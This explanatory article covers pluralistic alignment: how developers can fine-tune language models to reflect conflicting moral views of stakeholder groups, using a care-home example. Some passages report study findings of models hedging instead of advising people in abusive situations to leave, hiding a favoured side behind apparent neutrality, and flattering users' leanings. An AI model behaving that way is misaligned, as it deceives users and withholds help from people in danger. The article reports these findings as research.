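# Aligning language models to the moral views of several stakeholder groups with curated data

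## What the task is and the background it needs

Developers can change how a language model answers moral questions by training it further on examples chosen for this purpose. This is harder when the people affected by the answers hold conflicting moral views, and someone then has to decide which stakeholder groups count. A stakeholder group is a set of people with a claim to influence how the model answers, and it can be defined by country, faith, politics, role or some other stated criterion. Researchers call the wider field pluralistic alignment, which means training or designing a model to reflect differing human values instead of a single average.

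A small invented example shows most of the difficulty. A user asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to move an elderly parent into a care home. The developer has consulted two groups about such questions. Group 1, 60% of the people consulted, puts individual choice first. Group 2, the other 40%, puts duty to parents first. The model could give one of three responses. Response A tells the user that the choice is theirs alone, Response B weighs duty and choice together, and Response C tells the user that the move is wrong.

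A developer who trains the model toward A takes Group 1's side, and one who trains it toward C takes Group 2's. B looks safer, but some people in Group 2 may hold that a duty to a parent should not be weighed against convenience at all, and they would see B as already rejecting their view. The 60% figure also depends on whom the developer consulted, and a different selection of people could have produced a different majority.

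### How training shapes the answer

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of writing, adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model is still a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model at this stage, continued a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It produced George W. Bush's name, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and plant breeders' rights. Such a model might respond to the care-home question with more questions or a page from a forum thread.

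Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a model that answers users. A dataset is curated if developers select or write its examples to teach particular behaviour.

The simplest kind of dataset pairs each question with a finished answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar answers. Whoever writes the answer about the care home has to choose among A, B and C, and the dataset doesn't record that other people would have chosen differently.

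To create preference data, a rater (a person who judges or compares model responses) picks one of two responses, and the dataset records the choice. Nobody has to write an ideal answer. If the developer also records who made each choice, the dataset shows where the groups disagree. But raters can choose only among the responses they see, so nobody can prefer B if the model never produces it. A choice of A over C also doesn't show how strongly the rater preferred A, or why.

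According to Lambert, finished answers mainly teach format and the habit of following instructions, while preference data teaches style and subtler preferences that people find hard to quantify. Developers also use a newer kind of training that rewards answers they can verify, but they can't verify answers to the care-home question.

It would be impractical to have people compare every response a model produces during training. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that human ratings are expensive, slow and inconsistent. Developers therefore usually train a second model, called a reward model, on preference data so that the scores it gives responses fit the raters' choices. They then adjust the language model so that its responses earn higher scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of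 Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common way to model the comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers one response depends on the gap between the two scores. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the same kind of data without a separate reward model.

A single reward score causes problems when groups disagree. In the textbook's account, a high reward means that the majority of people think the response is good. Suppose all of Group 1's raters choose A over C, all of Group 2's choose C over A, and the developer pools the choices without recording who made them. The reward model will learn to score A somewhat above C. The small gap preserves the 60–40 split in the scores, but training the language model to maximise the score still moves it toward A for every user, including those in Group 2. In *Steps Towards the Pluralistic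 Alignment of Language Models*, Sorensen (2025) criticises both RLHF and DPO for maximising averaged preferences without explicitly accounting for how preferences vary.

### Which disagreements are moral

If one rater in Group 1 picks C over A, she may have clicked the wrong box, she may believe that people die sooner in care homes than in their children's houses, or she may find A curt. She may also think, unlike most of her group, that children owe their parents a home. Only this last reason is a moral disagreement with the rest of Group 1, but the dataset looks the same in all four cases.

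The developer should respond differently to each kind of disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) uses "noise" for variation that comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or plain mistakes, and the remedy is to correct the mistake or clarify the task. It uses "signal" for disagreement on tasks where raters must draw on their own beliefs and experiences, and recommends that researchers capture and analyse it. Disagreement about facts calls for evidence. If both groups agree after reading the same mortality figures, they disagreed about the facts rather than about duty. Differences of taste, such as over length or tone, call for a setting that the user can change.

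Probably little of the disagreement in ordinary preference data is moral. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) bases its list of causes on 100 randomly sampled disagreements from each of two datasets. Raters disagreed about how to organise a response, matters of personal taste, which of two refusals was better, and errors that some of them missed or minded less. A split vote alone is therefore weak evidence of a moral divide.

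It is hard to tell afterwards why raters disagreed. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) adds a record of how raters read the responses before choosing, on the theory that repeated rereading may indicate low confidence and abnormally fast reading may indicate carelessness. But in its data, raters who read less of a response did not disagree more, so reading behavior is at best a hint of the cause.

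*Beyond Consensus* (2026) draws another useful distinction, between systematic and random variation in raters' judgments. A model can learn only the systematic part, but even systematic variation may not reflect moral disagreement, because members of different groups can read an ambiguous text in reliably different ways. If "care home" brings to mind a pleasant residence for most of Group 1 and an understaffed ward for most of Group 2, the groups will consistently disagree, but they will be judging different acts. A short written reason from each rater would reveal this difference in interpretation, which the rater's choice alone would not show.

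*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values, which are broad priorities such as equality, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, and from moral judgements about right and wrong. In the care-home case, duty to parents is a value, the expectation that the eldest child takes the parent in is a norm, and "the move is wrong" is a moral judgement. Two people can share the value but disagree about the norm. Researchers are often vague about which of these they mean. When Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on socially desirable model behaviour, the label they used most often for a paper's target was "underspecified", and many papers did not properly define the population whose views were supposed to matter.

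### Value pluralism and relativism

When a disagreement between two groups does not come from error, fact or taste, value pluralists think both groups can be right to care about what they care about. They hold that there are many genuine values, that these can conflict, and that no common measure settles every conflict. Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of this view, argued for it from ordinary experience in his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*. He observed that people face choices between equally ultimate ends, and that realising some means sacrificing others. He thought that grading all values on one scale reduces moral decisions to calculations a slide rule could do. On this view, the care-home user loses something whichever way the decision goes, and neither group has misunderstood freedom or duty.

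Berlin opposed monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* breaks this view into three assumptions: every genuine question has one true answer, there is a dependable way to find that answer, and all the true answers are compatible with one another.

Pluralism is easy to confuse with relativism, which Berlin rejected. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, Berlin (1998) describes a relativist as someone who treats the choice between kindness and concentration camps as a matter of preference, like taking coffee with or without milk. Berlin thought that values are objective because pursuing them is part of being human. He held that the values people can pursue are finite in number (he suggested 74, or 122, or 26), and that a person with enough imagination can understand why someone else pursues a value that he does not. He could understand how people full of false beliefs about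 race came to Nazi values, and still hold that others had to fight them.

Critics have doubted the distinction since at least 1961, when Leo Strauss argued that Berlin's pluralism was relativism under another name. The coffee example is weaker than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a person who takes coffee black can easily understand someone who takes it white. The encyclopedia also finds Berlin unclear on what makes values objective. If a value is objective merely because people pursue it, then every value people pursue is objective. A better defence is that human nature supports a shared core of values, which explains the wide agreement that slavery is wrong. That defence seems sound for extreme cases, but it helps little with the care home, where both groups hold values well within that core.

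The distinction has practical consequences. A relativist developer could simply give each group the answer it already holds, an attitude the political theorist Steven Lukes mocked as "Liberalism for the liberals, cannibalism for the cannibals." A pluralist has reasons to hesitate, because members of Group 1 also have some duty to their parents, even if they rank it lower, and because some views should not shape the model however many people hold them.

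Sorensen goes further and argues that standard alignment work is monist because it assumes a single objective that is safe to maximise. Whether using a reward model commits developers to monism depends on how one reads Berlin. If values are strictly incomparable, scoring options A, B and C makes no sense. On a more moderate reading, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers consistent with everything he wrote from the 1930s on, there is no single scale for all values, but people can still compare options case by case. A score that summarises those comparisons does not then imply monism. Monism comes in later, when a developer pools two groups' comparisons and treats the result as what people want.

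### From shared judgements to disagreement as information

Early machine ethics datasets focused on cases where people agreed. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality, in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. They had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded scenarios with low agreement. They also steered writers away from divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. For longer scenarios, they used posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. This filtering would have excluded a question that splits people 60–40, like the care home one.

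This was reasonable, since testing whether a model grasps basic moral ideas at all requires questions with clear answers. But the agreement was partly local. The data came from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain, and annotators in India matched the commonsense labels 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged the gap and called for work with more stakeholders. They also collected about 1,000 contentious scenarios and checked whether a model's uncertainty could separate them from the clear ones. The three models they tested scored between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

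Other researchers then merged the commonsense part of ETHICS with similar collections into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) describes as a "textbook" of everyday ethics for AI research. In 2021, OpenAI introduced PALMS, a method for shifting a model's answers on sensitive topics with a small curated dataset. By then, others had begun to classify disagreement among raters instead of deleting it. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) traces two such schemes to 2021. One attributed disagreement to the rater, the text and the context, and the other also included rater error and imprecise instructions. Even so, the original release of HelpSteer2, an Nvidia preference dataset, still excluded samples with high disagreement, according to *Diverging Preferences*. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani,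 2026) surveys 70 works in and around a field that treats disagreement as part of what a model should learn.

### The steps in order

Wu and Bodhwani separate two questions that earlier work often ran together: what the model should do with disagreement, and whose judgements define success. The people in the second question are the reference population. A developer should settle both before collecting any data, which gives the task roughly this order:

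1. Decide what the model should do when groups disagree: present the range of views, answer from a named standpoint on request, or give each answer about as often as people in a stated population do.
2. Choose the groups and the people who speak for them.
3. Collect moral judgements from each group, in enough detail to tell them from errors, factual disputes and matters of taste.
4. Combine the judgements that conflict. This takes an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's judgements into one choice, ranking or probability distribution. The groups may also deliberate first, in search of an answer they can all accept.
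5. Write the training examples and check them.
6. Fine-tune one model on all the groups' judgements, or serve the groups separately.
7. Test whether the answers represent the groups.

The early choices affect how much the later ones matter. If the care-home model is meant to present both groups' views, the developer doesn't have to choose between A and C, but someone still has to decide how much space each view gets and which views are too extreme to include. If the model must give everyone the same verdict, that verdict depends almost entirely on the aggregation rule.

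## Deciding what the model should do when groups disagree

A developer can train the model to respond in a definite way when Group 1 and Group 2 disagree, without siding with either group. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways to do this: Overton pluralism (presenting the range of reasonable views), steerable pluralism (answering from a named standpoint on request) and distributional pluralism (matching how often people in a stated population give each answer).

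Other researchers want a single response that works for everyone. One approach is to choose a response that most people in every group accept. Another, called maximum equal approval, is to choose the response with the highest level of approval that the groups can share equally.

### Presenting the range of views

Political scientists use "Overton window" for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term to questions users ask a model. They count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Developers can add restrictions, such as safety rules. The window for a question x, written W(x), is the set of all reasonable answers. An Overton-pluralistic response covers all of them.

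In the care-home case, the model would explain why some people think the choice belongs to the user alone, why others think children owe their parents a home, and how someone else might weigh the two views. It would then let the user decide.

The best argument for this aim is that models tend to give moral advice too confidently. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compares models with people on moral dilemmas. People often declined to choose when the considerations were closely balanced, while the models usually committed to one option. Confident advice also sways readers, and Sorensen and colleagues argue that seeing several views encourages them to deliberate. Presenting several views suits users who have time to think and will make the decision themselves.

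Papers differ on how close models already are to presenting the range of views people hold. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that ordinary alignment training moves models closer, because trained models write longer responses that combine material a model without that training would spread over several responses. But Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, found that eight models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 on a coverage score with a maximum of 1.0. Both findings can be right, since a response can contain several views and still omit many others.

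A list of views can also leave a user without help when they need it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared advice from four low-cost models with the top-voted advice on 11,565 posts from a Reddit relationship forum. The models identified many of the same problems as the commenters. But on posts about abuse or threats to safety where commenters largely agreed that the poster should leave, the models recommended leaving roughly half as often as the commenters did, offering sympathy and hedging instead.

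The forum's voters reward blunt advice, so friends or counsellors might also have been more cautious than the commenters, and van Nuenen doesn't treat the forum as a standard of good advice. But the gap between humans and models widened as the commenters agreed more, whereas sensible caution would have narrowed it. Overton pluralism doesn't require models to be so cautious when people agree. Sorensen and colleagues have a separate category for correct answers, which includes those that the overwhelming majority of people from various backgrounds accept. If nearly everyone agrees that a person should leave a violent partner, the model can say so, though it is difficult to train it to recognise such cases.

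A model creates false balance when it treats a settled fact as disputed or gives a fringe opinion the same weight as a widely held one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that models state how much support each view has, but note that current models do this badly.

A model can also avoid giving a verdict in its replies while strongly favoring one side. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) asked six models 220 contested questions. On public policy, Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer 30B both avoided a verdict in about 88% of their replies. When the researchers forced them to pick a side on the same questions, Muse took a strong position on 73% and Sonnet on only 4%. A user reading the two models' advice would have had little way to see this difference.

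### Answering from a named standpoint

A steerable model takes two inputs, the question x and an attribute a, which can be a culture, a school of thought or a single value. Its response has to follow from a. For example, the model gives Response C and the reasons behind it if the user asks how someone who puts duty to parents first would see the move, and Response A if the user asks about someone who puts individual choice first.

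This aim suits a community that wants its own model, and writers, students and debaters who need to adopt a view they may not share. Sorensen and colleagues add that a model with one fixed outlook is of little use to people who don't hold it. Current models seem quite capable of arguing a case on request. When Pradhan and colleagues asked six models for the strongest argument for a given side, all six supplied it, averaging 3.87 on a scale where 4 means following the request completely.

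Problems arise when a model adopts a standpoint that nobody requested. In another part of the experiment, users mentioned which way they leaned and asked for help thinking the question through. On public policy, GPT-5.6 Terra, Ministral 14B and Qwen3.8-27B mostly followed the user's lean, while Grok 4.6 pushed its own position. A user who writes "I've been thinking it's time to move Mum" has shown a leaning toward A but hasn't asked for Group 1's answer. If the model gives that answer anyway, the user becomes more confident without hearing any objections.

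Information about the user can make models less even-handed when groups disagree. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) reports that models cover fewer views once a user's belief is known. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that models tended to agree with users more when given stored profiles of them, although the effect did not appear in every model.

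*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) proposes three habits to counter flattery. The model should mark a view as partial when other reasonable views exist, and point out where the user's view conflicts with them. It should change its position only for a reason, such as new evidence or a value the user had overlooked, and not because the user insists or is displeased.

Steering can also produce caricature. Some members of Group 2 would accept a care home for a parent who needs constant nursing, but a model given only the group's label may portray them all as people who would never consider it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites evidence that models told to adopt a viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped responses, and *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) warns that survey results for a group are not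 fixed properties of its members. Steering by a value ("put duty to parents first") is probably safer than steering by identity ("answer as a Catholic would"), because the model then has to infer less about what a group's members believe.

### Matching a population

Distributional pluralism has the most exact definition. Wu and Bodhwani write it as

P_model(y | x, g) ≈ P_people(y | x, g)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and g is the reference population. The left side is the probability that the model gives answer y, and the right side is the share of people in g who would give it. Suppose everyone in Group 1 would answer A and everyone in Group 2 would answer C. If users asked the care-home question 1,000 times, a model that matches the combined population would answer A about 600 times and C about 400 times.

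The choice of g matters a great deal. A model that answers A 60% of the time matches the combined population, in which everyone in Group 1 answers A and no one in Group 2 does. If the model also answers A 60% of the time when a researcher asks it to simulate each group separately, the total is still right, but the model is wrong about both groups.

Matching frequencies is the right aim for simulating a population. A researcher testing survey questions before paying for a real survey needs a model that reproduces minority answers at their true rate, including the unpleasant ones. An Overton-pluralistic model wouldn't work for this because it lists reasonable views without showing how many people hold each one.

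Frequency matching is a poor aim for giving advice. One user would get A and the next would get C, for no reason connected with their parents. It also passes on prejudice and harmful beliefs in proportion to how common they are. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that roughly 30% of adults worldwide think a child's proper upbringing requires physical punishment. A model matched to that population would recommend physical punishment to about three parents in ten. Developers could exclude such answers first, as Sorensen and colleagues suggest, but the model would then no longer match the population. For most open-ended questions, nobody has measured the frequencies that the model should match.

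### One response for every group

Some systems cannot offer several answers. If a forum needs one rule about which posts to remove, showing its members three reasonable rules doesn't settle which to use. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining judgements is useful when a system must choose an action, but they insist that a broadly acceptable response differs from an accurate picture of what people think.

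The simplest standard is that more than half of every group must accept the response. This protects a minority group better than a single combined vote, because a larger group can't outvote it. The standard still permits lopsided approval, such as 95% in one group and 51% in another.

Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, proposed maximum equal approval for controversial political topics. The model should give the answer that as many people as possible on each side say fairly includes their perspective, with the added requirement that the same percentage approve on each side. Stray rejects defining a neutral model as one that never changes anybody's mind. Developers could train such a model, but it would have to argue against users, hide important information or even lie whenever good evidence was about to persuade them.

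Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, turn this into a procedure. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two groups' approval of a response. The procedure first discards every response that some other response beats, meaning that the other does better with one group and at least as well with the other group. The responses that remain form the Pareto frontier. From these, it picks the one with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Some invented approval figures for the care-home question show how this works:

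| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the choice is the user's alone | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| B: weighs duty and choice together | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C: the move is wrong | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| D: gives each group's best case in turn | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| Refusal to answer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

Refusal has no gap, but D does better with both groups than either refusal or B, so those two are ruled out. That leaves A, C and D on the frontier, and D has the smallest gap of the three. Under the simpler standard, both B and D would pass.

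Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 divisive American policy issues with 7,434 participants. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI response on each, without knowing which model had written it. The responses included five models' ordinary answers, answers written for one side, and a "balanced" answer with a paragraph for each side. Every issue had at least one response that scored above 0.60 with both sides. The balanced answer averaged 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal side, and it was the maximum-equal-approval response on 60% of the issues. Answers written for a participant's own side scored only a little higher, at about 0.75.

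These scores are averages on a scale where 0.5 is neutral and 0.75 means "agree", so 0.68 means mild approval, not that 68% of people approved. Balance also reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval on abortion fell by 26% when the response moved from their own side to the balanced version. One participant rejected a balanced answer by writing, "There is no place for school vouchers, period." People like this object to including the other side at all, just as some members of Group 2 would object to any response that treats a duty to parents as one consideration among several.

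The case for equal approval is that people who disagree need a source of information they all trust. Stray and colleagues also appeal to John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing which side they will be on. Critics of formal equality answer that treating unequal sides equally preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that their rule gives a small group more weight than its numbers would, that favouring one side would drive the other to a different source, and that people often dispute which side has the power. The first reply is sound where the weaker side is also the smaller one, but it does not help a large group with little power.

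A response can also win approval from every side and still be false. Stray and colleagues expect participants to penalize misleading arguments from the other side, which would push responses toward accuracy, but they leave this for future research. They also chose issues where the dispute is mainly about values. Developers who use maximum equal approval must still decide who counts as a side. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that developers can only approximate neutrality and shouldn't always want it.

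### A fixed floor beneath the pluralism

All of these aims need limits, so someone has to decide which answers are reasonable, which standpoints a user may request and which sides deserve approval. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) points out that methods meant to broaden a model's range of perspectives still define which ones are "in bounds", and that some communities may prefer to stay out of AI systems.

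Kazeev and Phan want developers to set the limits first and state them openly. They argue that ordinary human preferences often help produce corruption, misinformation and other conditions that people say they want to escape. Where most people treat bribes and personal connections as the normal way to get a job, a model aligned to local preferences would help keep those practices going. Raters also tend to reward agreement over correction, so training on their approval teaches the model to flatter.

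Kazeev and Phan's floor has four parts. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the objective. Accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints, so a model may not trade any of them for a better result. A refusal satisfies all three constraints, but they treat it as a last resort because it doesn't solve the user's problem. They would let a model draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. They also rule out lies that would benefit the user, such as exaggerating a treatment's chances so that a patient keeps taking it.

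Above the floor, they welcome pluralism. They think language, manners and local conventions should vary freely, and so should advice on real conflicts of value, where the model should present the range of reasonable views. They mention reliance on family in old age and call advice that ignores it incompetent. Their account therefore leaves both A and C available on the care-home question.

An obvious objection is that the floor is itself a product of one culture. Kazeev and Phan admit that they defend it from within a tradition, but reply that each part is judged by something other than popular opinion. Accuracy is judged against reality, competence by outcomes, honesty against the model's own estimates of what is true, and lawfulness by whether authorities apply rules predictably and to everyone.

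This reply is convincing for accuracy. If the two groups disagree about death rates in care homes, the model should report the rates. It is weaker for the other parts:

- **Competence** depends on a goal. The user's career, the parent's health and peace in the family could each call for a different decision. Kazeev and Phan concede that picking among contested goals is a value choice, so competence can't settle the matter until somebody has made it.
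- **Honesty** without exceptions is a moral position. Many honest people would tell a comforting untruth to a father with dementia who asks every evening when he is going home. A stricter rule may well be right for a system that talks to millions, but some stakeholders will reject it.
- **Lawfulness**, as they define it, concerns how evenly authorities apply rules. It doesn't tell a developer what to do about an unjust law that authorities apply to everyone.

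The floor also seems too low to stop a model from endorsing caste segregation, which Kazeev and Phan want it to do. They allow a model to adapt to a value if no external benchmark proves one side right and taking either side respects all four commitments. "Castes should live apart" is a moral claim, so where no law forbids the practice, a model could apparently endorse it without getting a fact wrong or telling a lie. To rule out that endorsement, a developer needs a further principle, such as the equal standing of all people. That principle is easy to defend, but it isn't among the four commitments, so a developer who relies on it should say so.

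Kazeev and Phan say that public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already govern the floor in practice. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They see no need for a new institution, so developers would presumably still decide which challenges succeed.

### Norms negotiated for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should stop trying to satisfy everyone's combined preferences and instead train each system to follow norms suited to its role. All the relevant stakeholders would negotiate those norms, which could differ between systems. This approach is contractualist, meaning that it seeks standards that people with different values could all agree to.

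They argue that preferences are the wrong basis for deciding what a model should do. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but that doesn't show that the model ought to write them. A fair process might give copyright holders a veto, even though they are few. Similarly, if most raters don't notice a certain kind of abuse, a majority vote on what is harmful won't protect the people who suffer it.

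In the care-home case, the two groups would negotiate how a family adviser should behave, without settling whether A or C is true. They might agree that the adviser should ask what the parent wants, mention both the duty and the freedom to choose, and give a verdict only if the user requests one. The main attraction of this approach is that someone in Group 2 can accept all of these norms while still believing that the move is wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people will agree on such norms far more easily than on a ranking of outcomes. The approach also takes into account the parent, who has the most at stake but isn't the user.

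Groups may still fail to agree, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to handle this. Developers can use the norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. Where a system has little effect on people outside the group using it, each group can run its own. Where a system could seriously harm others, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope the parties will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

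Relying on hypothetical agreement is risky because someone has to judge what people would have accepted, and that person will often work for the developer. But it is hard to avoid, since nobody can hold a negotiation for every question, and some people, such as a parent with advanced dementia, can't negotiate at all and would need somebody to speak for them. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues for such shortcuts, proposing that AI systems use less demanding approximations of the agreement that people would ideally reach.

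Kazeev and Phan raise a different objection, that negotiation may endorse bribery or caste segregation if enough of the negotiators accept it. They therefore prefer fixed content to a fair procedure. But the example of caste segregation shows that fixed content also needs a moral justification, which a developer who skips negotiation has to supply alone. A reasonable compromise is to require factual accuracy from the start and negotiate the moral limits with the people they affect.

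### Choosing an aim for a particular use

One product can combine several aims. A general assistant might present a range of views by default and argue a single side when a user asks for an essay.

| Use | Suitable aim | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| General assistant, personal moral question | Present the range of views; on request, recommend from the values the user has stated | Give direct advice when someone is in danger |
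| General assistant, public controversy | Maximum equal approval | Settle the facts before seeking approval |
| A community's own model | Answer from the community's standpoint | Have members check it, and show where they disagree |
| Essays, debate practice and fiction | Answer from any permitted standpoint the user names | Don't infer the standpoint from the user's profile |
| Survey simulator | Match the population's answer frequencies | Check each subgroup, and keep it away from advice |
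| One rule that binds everyone, as on a shared forum | An answer that most people in every group accept | Consider a veto for those whom the rule could harm most |
| Specialised role, such as advising families in a hospital | Norms negotiated by patients, relatives and staff | Appoint someone to speak for people who can't take part |

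## Choosing the groups and the people who speak for them

Most of the aims above depend on people whom the developer still has to identify. Someone has to choose a population before a model can match its answers, and list the groups before anyone can check whether they all accept a response. The developer therefore has to decide which groups count and how much weight each one gets. It then has to find members of each group by sampling them, appointing them or accepting volunteers. Someone must also have the final say when the participants and the developer disagree.

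Mistakes in choosing the groups are hard to correct later. If the developer of the care-home model consults only adult children, even a perfect sample of them will leave out the parents.

### Fair principles instead of the true morality

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that developers can't avoid these decisions by asking moral philosophers for the correct answer. He thinks every major Western moral theory either has implications that people find very hard to accept or leaves too many questions open. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't convince everyone else by evidence and argument alone, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about value. Building one theory into a powerful technology would impose it on everyone who rejects it.

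Gabriel concludes that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair. Developers could look for an overlapping consensus, meaning principles that people already endorse for different reasons, or ask what principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance. They could also combine people's actual views, either with a formula or through discussion and a vote.

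Human rights are Gabriel's main candidate for an overlapping consensus. Some people support these rights because they think human life is sacred, and others because they see them as part of a contract between citizens and the state. But the most widely supported rights, such as the right not to be attacked, settle few questions. Both care-home groups could agree that nobody may abuse a parent and still disagree about the move. Rights to housing or health care would guide a model more often, but fewer people support them.

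An apparent consensus also depends on who took part. Gabriel discusses a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found agreement on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies wrote the largest share, and few documents came from Africa, Central Asia or South and Central America. The documents also differed on what words like "fairness" required.

The veil of ignorance avoids the problem of who takes part, since a thought experiment needs no participants. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* adds a practical reason to choose principles this way: the public can judge a principle more easily than a dataset of thousands of individual choices. But Gabriel expects people behind the veil to agree on fairly general things, such as safety and perhaps human control, so a developer who wants an answer about care homes still has to ask actual people.

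### Which groups count, and for how much

The simplest rule is to weight groups by their share of the population. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said ChatGPT should "reflect that weighted average, or whatever, of humanity's moral view". Fauria (2026) quotes the remark in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, an Associated Press story, and reports that scholars and believers replied that moral traditions often contradict one another. There is no obvious average of "the choice is yours alone" and "the move is wrong". An average also needs weights, and Altman doesn't say in this remark who would set them.

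Still, counting people equally has a strong moral basis. Gabriel notes that majority voting treats people as equals and tends to leave more of them living under rules they have endorsed. Its weakness is that a majority with mild opinions can overrule a few people who care intensely. This happened in sessions run by Collective Dialogues, a team funded by OpenAI. Each session included a few people who thought it was always wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, and majority voting produced policies they strongly opposed.

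Weighting by how much a group is affected would give such people more say if they also had more at stake. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. A developer could turn this idea into a rule for dividing the seats on a panel:

w_g = n_g s_g / Σ_h n_h s_h

Here n_g is group g's share of the population, s_g is the strength of each member's claim, and w_g is the group's share of the seats. The sum runs over all the groups. The table applies the rule to invented figures for a care-home adviser, with s_g set at 1 for adult children and care workers.

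| Group | Share of population | Seats if a parent's claim counts double | Seats if it counts four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult children | 70% | 56% | 40% |
| Elderly parents | 25% | 40% | 57% |
| Care workers | 5% | 4% | 3% |

The parents have a majority in the last column and a minority in the others. No measurement can show which column is right, so whoever sets s has a lot of power over the result. Weighting by population share still involves a judgement, because it sets every s to 1. That is hard to defend when one person may lose her home and another may lose some free time.

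Some of those affected can't speak for themselves. Gabriel asks whether the interests of animals and future people should count, and a developer who thinks they should has to appoint someone to represent them.

Expertise is a good reason to consult people but a weaker reason to let them decide. A nurse knows how residents fare in care homes, and a theologian knows what a tradition teaches about parents. But this knowledge doesn't show that they rank duty and freedom correctly, so Gabriel's worry about imposing one view on everyone applies to experts too. The main argument for giving experts more power is that the public can be badly wrong. Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present morality because people in the past accepted serious injustices, but scholars often accepted them too.

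For a general assistant, whose users mostly have similar stakes, allocating seats by population share is probably the fairest starting point. Developers of a specialised adviser should reserve more seats for the people whose lives its answers could change most.

### Sampling, appointing and accepting volunteers

If a developer samples a group's members at random, it can calculate how far the sample's views are likely to differ from the whole group's. When about half the group holds a view, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(0.25/n), where n is the number of people sampled. For a sample of 1,000 people from the general population, the margin is 3 percentage points. That sample would include only about 20 members of a faith that makes up 2% of the population, and the margin for them would be 22 points. To learn what small groups think, the developer has to recruit more of their members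 than a proportional sample would include.

In practice, samples are rarely random. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) describes what ten teams learned from using grants of $100,000 each to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists also tended to support AI models' behaviour in general. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with limited access to digital technology. Recruiting more people the same way wouldn't solve either problem.

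Developers may reach people and still fail to capture their views. A team from Rappler, a Philippine news organisation, held discussion groups online and in person, but speech-recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog, Binisaya and Hiligaynon. Another team, Ubuntu-AI, addressed a different barrier by paying African creatives for their contributions. Many teams also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, so a developer who consults people only once may record views that those people soon change.

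Appointment is faster and suits questions that need deep knowledge of a tradition, but the organiser's contacts largely determine who gets invited. An open call avoids this but attracts people with strong views, spare time or a wish to cause trouble. According to *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), unmoderated public processes need better ways to tell bad-faith submissions from unpopular but legitimate minority views. A developer who deletes every submission that most people dislike will remove sincere minority views as well as bad-faith submissions.

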